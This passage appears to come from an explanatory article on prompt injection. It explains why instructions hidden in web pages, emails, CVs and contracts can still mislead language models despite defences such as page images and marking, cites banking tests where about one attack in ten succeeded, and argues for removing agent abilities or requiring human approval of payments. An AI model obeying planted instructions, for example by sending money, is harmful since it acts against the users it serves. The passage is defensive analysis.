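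The second row is the most durable support for that argument. A person doing the same job would ignore most instructions in plain view, but comparing the page with the text can't detect them, because they appear in both. A reviewer could reject the file, but web pages, emails and many CVs reach a model before anyone has read them. Page images and marking make the model less likely to obey but don't rule it out. Even in the best result from the banking tests, attacks succeeded in nearly one case in ten.

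How much harm these attacks can still do depends heavily on what the model is used for. A model that summarises contracts for a lawyer who also reads them can do little damage by following instructions hidden in one. If an agent reads strangers' email and can also send money, the reliable safeguard is to remove one of those abilities or require a person to approve each payment.
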